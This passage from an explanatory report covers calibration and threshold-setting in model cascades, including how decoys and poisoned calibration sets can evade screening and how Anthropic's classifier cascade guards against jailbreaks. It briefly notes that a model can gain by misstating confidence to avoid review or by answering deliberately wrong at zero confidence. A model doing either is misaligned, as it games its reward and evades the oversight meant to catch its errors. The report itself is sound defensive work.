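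| Signal | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate scoring model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Verbal confidence after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The first row is what a model would get by claiming certainty on every question. It was right on 63% of HotpotQA questions, which gives 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. Answer-token probability had the best ranking on HotpotQA despite terrible calibration. Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated values to the model's reasoning. The model has usually committed to an answer before it writes the final one, so the answer tokens look nearly certain. The probe had fairly good calibration, but its ranking was close to chance. An operator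 choosing between the two by ECE would pick the worse signal for routing.

The differences between the two halves of the table matter at least as much. The scoring model's ECE rose from 0.07 on questions like those it had trained on to 0.24 on the others, and the probe's rose from 0.10 to 0.38. A score that an operator validated on last year's questions may therefore be much less well calibrated when customers start asking about something new.

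Verbal confidence tends to cluster at a few high values. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence. On eight mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B was right 59% of the time, with an ECE of 0.34 and an AUROC of 0.72. On eight general benchmarks, its ECE was 0.47 and its AUROC 0.66. Although Qwen3-8B was severely overconfident, its scores still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

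Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the inflated confidence scores of two instruction-tuned models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. They substantially improved calibration by intervening on these components while the model ran. However, an operator needs access to the model's internals to do this, which removes the main practical advantage of verbal confidence.

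Larger models can do considerably better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of specific words from well-known books, and facts the models couldn't know, such as the colour of one kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and reporting 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

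Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had reported 82.7% confidence on every question, its Brier score would have been 0.143, so its score of 0.103 shows that it gave lower confidence to many of the answers it got wrong. Confidence scores like these are useful for routing, but cascades usually put a small, cheap model first. In this test, the larger model of each generation was consistently better calibrated than the smaller models. A benchmark result for a company's best model is therefore a poor guide to the small model that would make the routing decision.

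A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be far too confident, so studies that seem to disagree about these models are mostly compatible. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found the same advantage on tests that require a lot of reasoning but a less consistent one on tests of factual knowledge, where small reasoning models trained on worked examples were often worse calibrated. Open reasoning models also said "I don't know" much less often. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are often overconfident and that longer reasoning sometimes makes this worse.

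Running a reasoning model more than once helps, particularly when the system combines two signals. Del and colleagues tested three mid-sized open reasoning models on 17 tasks and measured AUROC:

| Tasks | Verbal, 1 run | Verbal, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
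| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two runs that combined agreement with verbal confidence ranked answers better than eight runs with either signal alone. With two runs, agreement is either 1, if the answers match, or 0.5, if they differ, and verbal confidence separates the answers within each group. At the prices used above, two runs raise the average cost per case from 4 to 5, while eight raise it to 11. The better ranking has to prevent enough escalations or errors to justify the added cost. This is more likely in mathematics than in law, where verbal confidence from a single run had an AUROC of only 0.574.

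### Ranking at a strict threshold

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a cascade uses one. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested models as safety classifiers at a threshold strict enough to flag at most 1% of harmless texts. When QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered without its reasoning step, token probabilities caught 30.6% of harmful texts at that threshold and verbal confidence caught 10.0%. On several datasets, verbal confidence caught none.

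This happened although the two scores ranked the texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of values that models use when they state confidence. If a model rates 3% of harmless texts at exactly 95 and none higher, a threshold can flag all of those texts or none of them. To flag less than 1% of harmless texts, the operator has to let through everything rated 95, including harmful texts. Token probabilities take more distinct values, so the operator can set a threshold in between.

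Reasoning made the token probabilities less useful at this threshold. A version of Llama-3-8B trained for safety classification caught 40.0% of harmful texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning raises accuracy overall. As the model reasoned, its scores moved towards 0 or 1, whether its answer was right or wrong. In one example, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Any threshold low enough to catch the less obvious harmful texts therefore also flags many harmless ones.

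Two methods have partly helped. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised the proportion it caught after reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. In the related task of detecting answers that a source document doesn't support, averaging the two modes' scores generally matched or beat the better mode on each dataset.

Performance at 1% matters most for screening cascades that escalate to human reviewers, since a cheap second classifier can handle far more false alarms.

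### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then adjusts the model to make rewarded outputs more likely. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer, and a wrong answer gets 0 however confident the model was. Damani and colleagues found that this training worsened calibration on unfamiliar datasets, raising expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.40 to 0.46.

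Their alternative relies on a proper scoring rule, a way of grading stated probabilities under which an honest report gives the best expected result. Squared error has this property. Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model reports q. The error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

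The expected squared error is smallest when the reported confidence q equals the true chance p. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected error is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Many natural-looking scoring rules aren't proper, meaning that an honest report doesn't always minimize the expected penalty. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would encourage exaggeration.

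RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) subtracts the squared error from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. This might seem to invite a trick in which the model gives an obviously wrong answer, reports zero confidence, and collects a perfect calibration score. But with an honest report, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model always does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

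Under some other proper scoring rules, a model can do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by trying to answer correctly. With the logarithmic score, the deliberately wrong answer scores 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. Damani and colleagues therefore require a scoring rule with a bounded penalty. All of these results also assume that nothing else depends on the reported confidence, which isn't true of a model that gains by avoiding review.

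On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 compared with ordinary training, and accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its ECE only to 0.34, whereas an RLCR model that skipped this analysis still reached 0.09. On the other datasets, ECE after RLCR was 0.21, so the model remained badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions. When the model answered the same question several times, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

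*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after similar training, most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence. This change is more directly useful for routing because a confidence threshold could catch those errors.

Wang and colleagues identify a weakness in all training of this kind. The model learns only from the confidence values it outputs, so if it almost never outputs 0.3, it gets almost no feedback on whether 0.3 would have been better. They prove that when one value has probability 1 − ε, the total training signal on which values the model favors is at most 2ε. In their RLCR experiment with Qwen3-8B, the trained model was right 39.1% less often on MinervaMath, a harder set of problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that AUROC didn't improve during training, which is hard to reconcile with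 their own benchmark results, where RLCR raised average AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model to use the whole confidence scale. It samples 50 answers to each training question and sets each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers for each target value and learns to reproduce the reasoning only from correct answers.

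CalibSFT followed by RLCR reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 0.31 to 0.18 on the general ones, and raised AUROC on both. On the general benchmarks, CalibSFT alone cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the scores became better calibrated on average but less useful for choosing which answers to escalate.

### Training the small model to doubt its mistakes

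Gatekeeper, a method that Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, designed for cascades, adjusts the first model's probabilities instead of its stated confidence. It takes a model that has already learned its task and trains it further with the loss

loss = α × (loss on examples it gets right) + (1 − α) × (loss on examples it gets wrong)

For an example the model gets right, the loss is the usual −log p(true category), which rewards greater confidence. For an example it gets wrong, the loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform, so training pushes them towards 0.1 each if there are ten categories. This teaches the model to be unsure about the examples it gets wrong, rather than to answer them correctly. The cascade then applies an ordinary threshold to the model's highest probability or its entropy.

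The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls the balance between separating right answers from wrong ones and keeping the first model accurate. A low value gives the best separation, but the first model loses some accuracy on hard cases. A high value preserves accuracy but improves the separation less. The loss on hard cases is acceptable if the second stage handles them well and the escalation budget is large enough, but it is a problem when the second stage is unavailable or only slightly better.

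Rabanser and colleagues score a cascade by how much of the possible improvement over random escalation it achieves. A score of 1 means that it escalates all of the first model's mistakes before any of its correct answers. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in front of a 7-billion-parameter one, Gatekeeper raised this score sevenfold on the easier ARC science questions and tenfold on the harder ones. Since the score can't exceed 1, a tenfold improvement means that the untuned model scored at most 0.1, which makes it a weak baseline. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, Gatekeeper doubled the score. Instructing the language model to lower its confidence when unsure, or to answer "N" if it didn't know, gave no reliable improvement.

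The method also assumes that the larger model is right whenever the smaller one is, but this wasn't true for the headlines about gold in FrugalGPT.

### Why calibration is not a security guarantee

Even a perfectly calibrated score describes only the average over a group of cases. Suppose a messaging service delivers every message with less than a 2% chance of being a scam and sends the rest to a second stage. Its first-stage classifier gives 10,000 messages a 1% chance of being a scam, and exactly 100 of them are scams. The classifier is perfectly calibrated for this group, but the service still delivers all 100 scams.

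The 100 scams might come from 100 people who each sent one by chance among many ordinary messages. They might also all come from one fraudster who has found a wording that the classifier scores as 99% harmless. In the second case,

P(scam | score) = 1%, but P(scam | score and sent by the fraudster) = 100%

Calibration only guarantees that the score is right on average. Every message from a fraudster can be harmful without making the score any less calibrated, because thousands of harmless messages from other people keep the average at 99%.

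Monitoring calibration also reveals little if the fraudster sends more of the same scams. Another 100 would bring the group to 200 scams in 10,100 messages, or about 2%. The number of victims may have doubled, but the gap between the score and the observed frequency is only one percentage point. The operator can measure even that gap only after finding out which of the delivered messages were scams.

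A quality cascade has the same problem. If an insurer's model is right on 95% of the claims it approves with a confidence of 0.95, the insurer can estimate roughly how many bad approvals to expect from ordinary claimants. But that accuracy doesn't limit how often a claimant can succeed after learning what kind of claim gets that score. Good ranking doesn't help much either, since an AUROC of 0.99 is also an average, and a small set of inputs can still always score on the wrong side of the threshold.

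Calibration still gives the operator a good estimate of the total number of scams that will get through, as long as messages resemble those on which the operator measured it. The operator can use that estimate to judge whether the second stage needs more capacity. The estimate fails when an attacker studies the classifier and changes what they send. The attacker then deliberately creates a distribution shift after the classifier is fixed, and aims it at the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

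An operator can require more than average calibration. The score can be calibrated separately within subgroups, such as new accounts, messages with links, or messages in a particular language. This requirement is known as multicalibration when there are many overlapping groups. Suppose the first stage gives each of 10,000 messages a 1% chance of being a scam, and 100 of them are scams. If 1,000 of the messages came from accounts less than a week old and contained 80 of the scams, the score was right overall but too low for new accounts, where the rate was 8%, and too high for the rest, where it was about 0.2%. After separate calibration, messages from new accounts score 8% and go to the second stage, which then checks 1,000 more messages, including 80 of the 100 scams.

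This is an improvement, and it gives the fraudster extra work, but the fraudster may be able to buy older accounts. If all 80 scams move to the older group, it contains 100 scams in 9,080 messages, a rate of 1.1%. Even after the operator recalibrates, the score stays below the 2% threshold and the service delivers every scam. Subgroup calibration therefore works best when the feature that defines the groups is difficult or expensive to change. Even then, it limits only the average harm within each group the operator has defined, so every message from a single sender can still be harmful.

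Smaller groups make scams harder to hide, but the operator soon has too little data on each group. In a group of 100 messages with a true scam rate of 2%, there is a 13% chance of seeing no scams, so the group may look safe. Treating each sender as a separate group would expose a fraudster who keeps using one account, if someone reports or checks the messages, but the operator would have no history for an account on its first day. If each group held only one message, calibration would require the classifier to be right about every message, and the service would not need a second stage.

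## Setting and learning the threshold

To turn a score into a deferral rule, the operator must choose the threshold at which escalation starts. The operator can set it by fixing the share of cases that go to the second stage, weighing the harm of an error against the resources an escalation uses, or capping the share of harmful cases that the first stage may miss.

### Three cut-offs from one table

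Suppose a messaging service tests its first-stage classifier on 1,000 past messages, 20 of which were scams. For simplicity, assume the classifier has five possible scores and the second stage is always right.

| Suspicion score | Messages | Scams | Share that are scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1 | 0.125% |

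If the service can escalate only 5% of messages, it escalates the 50 that score 0.7 or more. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of their test cascades this way. They found the confidence below which a chosen share of clean training questions fell, then kept it fixed in use.

If a review costs $1 and a missed scam costs $20, a review is worth its price when the chance of a scam is above 5%, so the service escalates everything that scores 0.5 or more. To miss at most 10% of scams, it has to lower the threshold to 0.3, because a threshold of 0.5 misses three of the 20 scams, or 15%.

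| Rule | Threshold | Messages escalated | Scams missed | Cost of reviews and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate 5% | 0.7 | 50 | 6 | $170 |
| $1 per review, $20 per miss | 0.5 | 100 | 3 | $160 |
| Miss at most 10% of scams | 0.3 | 200 | 1 | $220 |

Each rule implies a dollar cost for a missed scam, even if the operator never states one. Escalating messages that score 0.7 but not those that score 0.5 makes sense only if a missed scam costs between about $7 and $17. The 10% cap makes sense only if a missed scam costs between $50 and $800. Working out this cost is a useful check on a budget or cap that someone chose because it was a round number.

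Only the cost rule needs calibrated scores or, as here, the observed share of scams at each score. An operator who applied the 5% cut-off directly to these scores would escalate every message, because even the lowest score is 0.1. The cap needs a set of known scams instead.

### Tuning cascades of language models

In a two-stage cascade, the operator can try every threshold. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) does this for a cascade that grades students' work. Both models grade everything in advance, so the result of any threshold is easy to compute. The method tries 99 thresholds on the small model's verbal confidence, from 0.01 to 0.99, and discards any that another threshold beats on both cost and accuracy. From the rest, it picks the cheapest one that keeps kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's. For one small model,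 Gemini Lite, no threshold met this requirement, so the method used the one with the highest kappa.

Ties limit the choice of threshold for token probabilities as well as for verbal confidence. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of exactly 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, so no threshold can produce an escalation rate between 54.3% and 100%.

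Longer cascades are harder to tune because every model except the last has its own threshold. If the operator tries 40 values for each threshold, a two-model cascade has 40 possible settings and a five-model cascade has 2.56 million. The thresholds also interact, because a later model receives mostly questions that were difficult for the earlier ones, so its error rate is higher than it would be on all questions.

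Zellinger and Thomson replace the search with a statistical model of how the confidence scores of neighbouring models vary together. They fit it to about 300 labelled examples, then use an optimiser to find the thresholds that minimise errors plus a weighted cost. They tested all 26 cascades that can be built from five of Meta's Llama models, on six benchmarks. For cascades of three or more models, the area under the curve of errors against cost was 4.3% smaller than with Bayesian optimisation, a general-purpose search method, and 2.0% smaller than with the 40-value grid. With at most 30 labelled examples, the reductions were 10.2% and 5.6%. For two-model cascades, the method did about as well as the alternatives, so a simple search is enough for most cascades in use.

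*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) also allows each model to decline to answer, which raises the number of thresholds from k − 1 to 2k − 1 for k models. A three-model cascade then has five thresholds, and trying 40 values for each gives about 102 million combinations. The user sets one penalty for cost and another for abstaining, and an optimiser derives the thresholds from them.

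### What a clean test can support

A threshold can do well in a test by luck. In the table above, a threshold of 0.3 missed one of the 20 scams, or 5%, which is below the 10% cap. But a threshold that really misses 10% of scams would miss at most one in 20 about 39% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that the threshold meets the cap.

The calculation is simplest when there are no misses at all. If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance that a threshold catches all of 300 known scams is

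0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the miss rate were 1%, the chance of finding no misses in 300 checked cases would be about 5%, and at any higher miss rate it would be smaller. Finding no misses in 300 cases therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. If the operator finds one miss, the same claim requires 473 cases.

The 300 cases have to be scams. If the operator checks 300 ordinary messages that the first stage cleared and finds no scam, the bound applies to the share of cleared messages that are scams. That can be a very weak claim, because in a service where 0.2% of all messages are scams, a first stage that never escalated anything would pass this test 55% of the time.

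*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general method for choosing a threshold. The operator picks a risk limit α, such as a 10% miss rate, and an error level δ, such as 5%, and lists some candidate thresholds. The operator then uses the calibration cases to test, for each candidate, the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α. Each test gives a p-value, an upper limit on how likely a result this good would be if that hypothesis were true. With no misses in n cases, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, which is the calculation above.

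Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one that is too risky will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds tested. With 99 thresholds and a 1% limit, the operator would then need 756 known scams without a miss instead of 299. Fixed-sequence testing doesn't require these extra examples if the operator knows in advance which thresholds are safest. It starts with the threshold that escalates the most, moves towards those that escalate less, and stops at the first one whose p-value is above δ. It makes a mistake only if it accepts the first threshold in the sequence that is too risky, so δ doesn't need to be divided.

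Suppose the messaging service collects 200 known scams, and their scores are distributed like those of the 20 in the table. A threshold of 0.1 escalates everything, so it passes. A threshold of 0.3 misses 10 scams. If the true miss rate were 10%, the probability of missing 10 or fewer would be about 0.008, so this threshold also passes. A threshold of 0.5 misses 30 scams, or 15%, so it fails and the procedure stops. The service can use 0.3 and claim, with 95% confidence, that the first stage misses at most 10% of scams.

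Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a less demanding guarantee. For misses, their rule picks the threshold that escalates least while satisfying

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The rule adds 1 to count the next scam as a miss before it arrives. This works because, if the next scam is like the n calibration scams, any of the n + 1 is equally likely to come last. The next scam's expected loss is therefore the average loss over all n + 1, and its own unknown loss can't be more than 1.

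With no misses and a 1% limit, this rule needs only 99 scams. It would even accept the threshold of 0.3 on the original 20 scams, since (1 + 1) / 21 is 9.5%. However, the limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. One of the paper's experiments used the rule to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it missed more than 10% in many of the splits. An operator who will keep one threshold for a year probably wants the stronger guarantee.

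Conformal risk control also requires that escalating more cases never increases the loss on any case. First-stage misses meet this condition, but the total errors of a quality cascade don't, because the second model sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when this condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the operator chose.

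*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. A question that only the small model gets right then counts as an error at every threshold, so the repaired method never counts fewer errors for a cascade than its second model makes alone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead proves that the guarantee follows from stability, which roughly means that adding one case hardly changes the chosen threshold. Learn then Test doesn't require the loss to be monotone. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes a language-model cascade by Jung and colleagues whose threshold comes with an accuracy guarantee and which used the strongest model up to 82.5% less.

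### When future cases differ

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Learn then Test assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the distribution the cascade will face. Conformal risk control assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the next case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that exchangeability may not hold in practice. For example, a fraudster violates it by changing the wording of a scam after the operator has set the threshold.

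Angelopoulos and colleagues consider some kinds of change. For example, an operator who knows that messages with links are now twice as common can give them twice the weight in calibration. This works as long as the chance that each kind of message is a scam stays the same. A fraudster who copies the wording of real delivery notices changes that chance, so the weights no longer help.

For arbitrary changes, the paper bounds the miss rate by α plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the total variation distance between old and new cases, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. If the new scams use wording that never occurred in the calibration set, this distance is 1 and the bound no longer limits the miss rate.

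The operator can also calibrate against an attack directly. The operator first chooses which alterations to guard against, such as changing every pixel of an image by at most a fixed amount, then finds the highest loss that any of them could cause in each calibration case and uses those losses to set the threshold. The guarantee then covers altered inputs, but only if attackers keep to those alterations. It is easy to specify a limit on pixel changes but much harder to list every way of rewording a scam. The calibration cases must also be sound.

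### Learning from escalated cases only

An operator without a calibration set can start the cascade and adjust the threshold as results come in. But these results come mostly from escalated cases, because usually nobody checks the others.

Because of this, overestimates of the small model's accuracy last much longer than underestimates. Suppose the small model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.8. If it is wrong on the first three that the cascade escalates, the estimated accuracy is too low. The cascade then escalates more of these questions, and the new labels correct the estimate. If it is right on the first three, which has a 22% chance of happening, the estimated accuracy is 100%. The cascade then stops escalating these questions, gets no more labels, and keeps the wrong estimate.

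Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, measured how much loss this causes. They simulated 100,000 questions, with the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 as the first stage and human experts who are always right as the second. The model answered each question 20 times, and agreement among the answers served as its confidence. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question waiting for an expert. The experts finished a question in only 35% of rounds.

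Their method, KL-PBD, replaces the average accuracy at each confidence level with the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the labels so far. After three correct answers out of three, this lower bound is only about 1%, so the cascade keeps escalating. If the review fee were the only cost of escalation, the model would need at least 49 correct answers in a row at one confidence level before the cascade accepted its answers there. A variant, KL-PBD+, needs less evidence.

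The table gives each method's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best possible policy. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, so a regret of 100 is equivalent to 100 extra wrong answers.

| How the cascade estimates accuracy | NuminaMath (mathematics) | MedMCQA (medical questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (KL-PBD) | 424 | 100 |
| Lower bound, less cautious (KL-PBD+) | 108 | 40 |
| Average of the labels so far | 1,057 | 2,237 |
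| Agreement taken as accuracy, no learning | 232 | 2,579 |
| Lower bound, ignoring the queue | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On the medical questions, agreement predicted accuracy poorly. Even when all 20 answers matched, the model was right only 79% of the time. Using agreement without learning therefore led to high regret, as did learning from simple averages. The regret from averages grew in proportion to the number of questions, from 234 after 10,000 to 4,718 after 200,000, while KL-PBD's rose only from 52 to 115. On the mathematics questions, agreement predicted accuracy well enough that using it without learning beat KL-PBD, though not KL-PBD+.

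The last row has a different cause. When experts are slow, each escalation delays the ones behind it, so the best threshold changes with the length of the queue. A cascade that ignores the queue escalates questions that aren't worth the wait. Saketos and colleagues assume throughout that questions arrive independently from one fixed distribution, so their results don't cover a screened party who reacts to the threshold.

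### Second looks at random

The direct way to learn about cleared cases is to check some of them at random. *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (Nie, Ding et al., 2024) describes an early system that does a form of this while learning a cascade during operation. The system first sends almost everything to a large language model and trains two smaller models on its answers. At each step, it also skips straight to the large model with a small probability. The cascade was about as accurate as the large model at up to 90% lower cost. But the probability of skipping ahead shrinks over time, so eventually almost all the labels come from cases that the small models escalated. An operator who expects the traffic to change would do better to keep the probability above some minimum.

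If every cleared case has the same known chance of being rechecked, a service can estimate its total misses from the ones it finds. Suppose it clears 95,000 messages, rechecks a random 1% of them (950 messages), and finds two scams. Since it rechecked one message in 100, it estimates that it missed 200 scams in total. With only two found, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 722. The estimate also leaves out scams that the recheck fails to recognise.

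The precision of the estimate depends on the number of scams found, so the sample has to grow as scams become rarer. The table shows how many checks the service needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one scam, and how many it needs to find about 25, which gives a standard error of 20% of the estimate.

| Scams among cleared messages | Checks to find at least one | Checks for a 20% standard error |
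|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 |

At one in 1,000, a useful estimate requires five times as many checks as there are escalations. At one in 10,000, the service would have to check more messages than it cleared. The service can pool several weeks of checks, but the estimate is then an average over those weeks, so the service may notice a new scam late.

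The service can find more scams with the same number of checks by sampling more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 5,000 of the cleared messages scored just below it and 90,000 scored lower, and the service checks 500 from each group. Each scam found in the higher-scoring group then represents 10 missed scams, and each one found in the lower-scoring group represents 180. If the service finds five in the higher group and one in the lower, it estimates 50 + 180 = 230 missed scams. The drawback is that the one scam from the lower group accounts for most of the estimate. The service still needs to check some low-scoring messages, because a fraudster who has learned to get past the classifier may well be sending messages that score near zero.

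### Moving a learned threshold

When a threshold is set from recent traffic, anyone who sends that traffic can shift it. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day and always escalates the top-scoring 5%, or 5,000. If someone adds 5,000 harmless decoys that outscore everything else, the service escalates 5,250 of the 105,000 messages. The decoys take 5,000 of those places, leaving only 250 for genuine cases instead of 5,000.

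A service with a fixed cut-off would still escalate the original 5,000 cases, along with the 5,000 decoys. The decoys would not cause any scams to escape, but they would double the second stage's work. If the second stage is a model, the operator can pay the larger bill for a day. If it relies on human reviewers, the extra cases may have to wait. Fixing the rate therefore protects the budget but makes the service less safe, while fixing the cut-off does the opposite.

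Hiding one particular message takes fewer decoys. If a scam would normally rank 3,000th, about 2,100 decoys with higher scores push it below the top 5%. The same thing can happen in a quality cascade with a fixed escalation rate, where customers who make easy questions look hard take places from customers whose questions really are hard.

Decoys can also corrupt what the cascade learns. In the first table, 6 of the 40 messages that scored 0.7 were scams, and the service escalated messages at any score where more than 5% were scams. If someone adds 100 harmless messages that score 0.7, reviewers correctly label them harmless, and the scam rate at that score falls to 6 in 140, or 4.3%. A service that learns a separate rate for each score then stops escalating messages that score 0.7. It gets no more labels for them, so its estimate stays low even after the decoys stop and the true rate returns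 to 15%. Random second looks would eventually reveal the change.

A calibration set has the same weakness if outsiders can add to it, for example by reporting scams. Suppose the service repeats its Learn then Test calibration with a 10% limit after someone has reported 300 crude scams, all scoring 0.9, in addition to the 200 ordinary ones. A threshold of 0.5 still misses 30 of the ordinary scams, but that is now only 6% of the 500 scams in the set, so the threshold easily passes the test. The operators raise the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and believe, with 95% confidence, that the service misses at most 10% of scams, but it actually misses 15% of the ordinary ones.

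## Cascades that screen for harmful use

Several AI developers run screening cascades on their own traffic to stop their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one in unusual detail. It guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It mainly targets jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help it would normally refuse. Universal jailbreaks are the most dangerous kind because one strategy works on most questions in a field.

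### A probe in front of a classifier

Anthropic's earlier safeguard used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Each could miss harm that was clear only from the prompt and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. It was harder to get past but used 50% more compute.

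To reduce the cost, they put a classifier about a third as large in front of it. The small classifier read everything and escalated about 10% of exchanges. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of it. This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier alone, although switching to a newer large classifier accounted for a factor of 3. Most of the remaining cost was now in the first stage.

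The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on activations that Claude already computes as it generates text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

In the production version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores the exchange throughout the answer. It averages over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger an escalation. When the average exceeds the threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two raw scores:

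final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Because the probe's score also counts toward the final score, it can correct a mistake by the classifier. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 1.2, so the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have cleared.

### Escalating instead of refusing

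Cunningham and colleagues tested this system in a shadow deployment, scoring real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of them. The full system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

If the probe had refused those exchanges itself, it would have refused about one exchange in 18, nearly all of them probably harmless. A developer with only one classifier has to set a high threshold to avoid this, which lets more harmful exchanges through. In a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage leads only to one run of the second classifier and perhaps a short delay, so the developer can set a much lower threshold. For their earlier two-classifier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from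 internal red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system.

### Recall and false alarms in series

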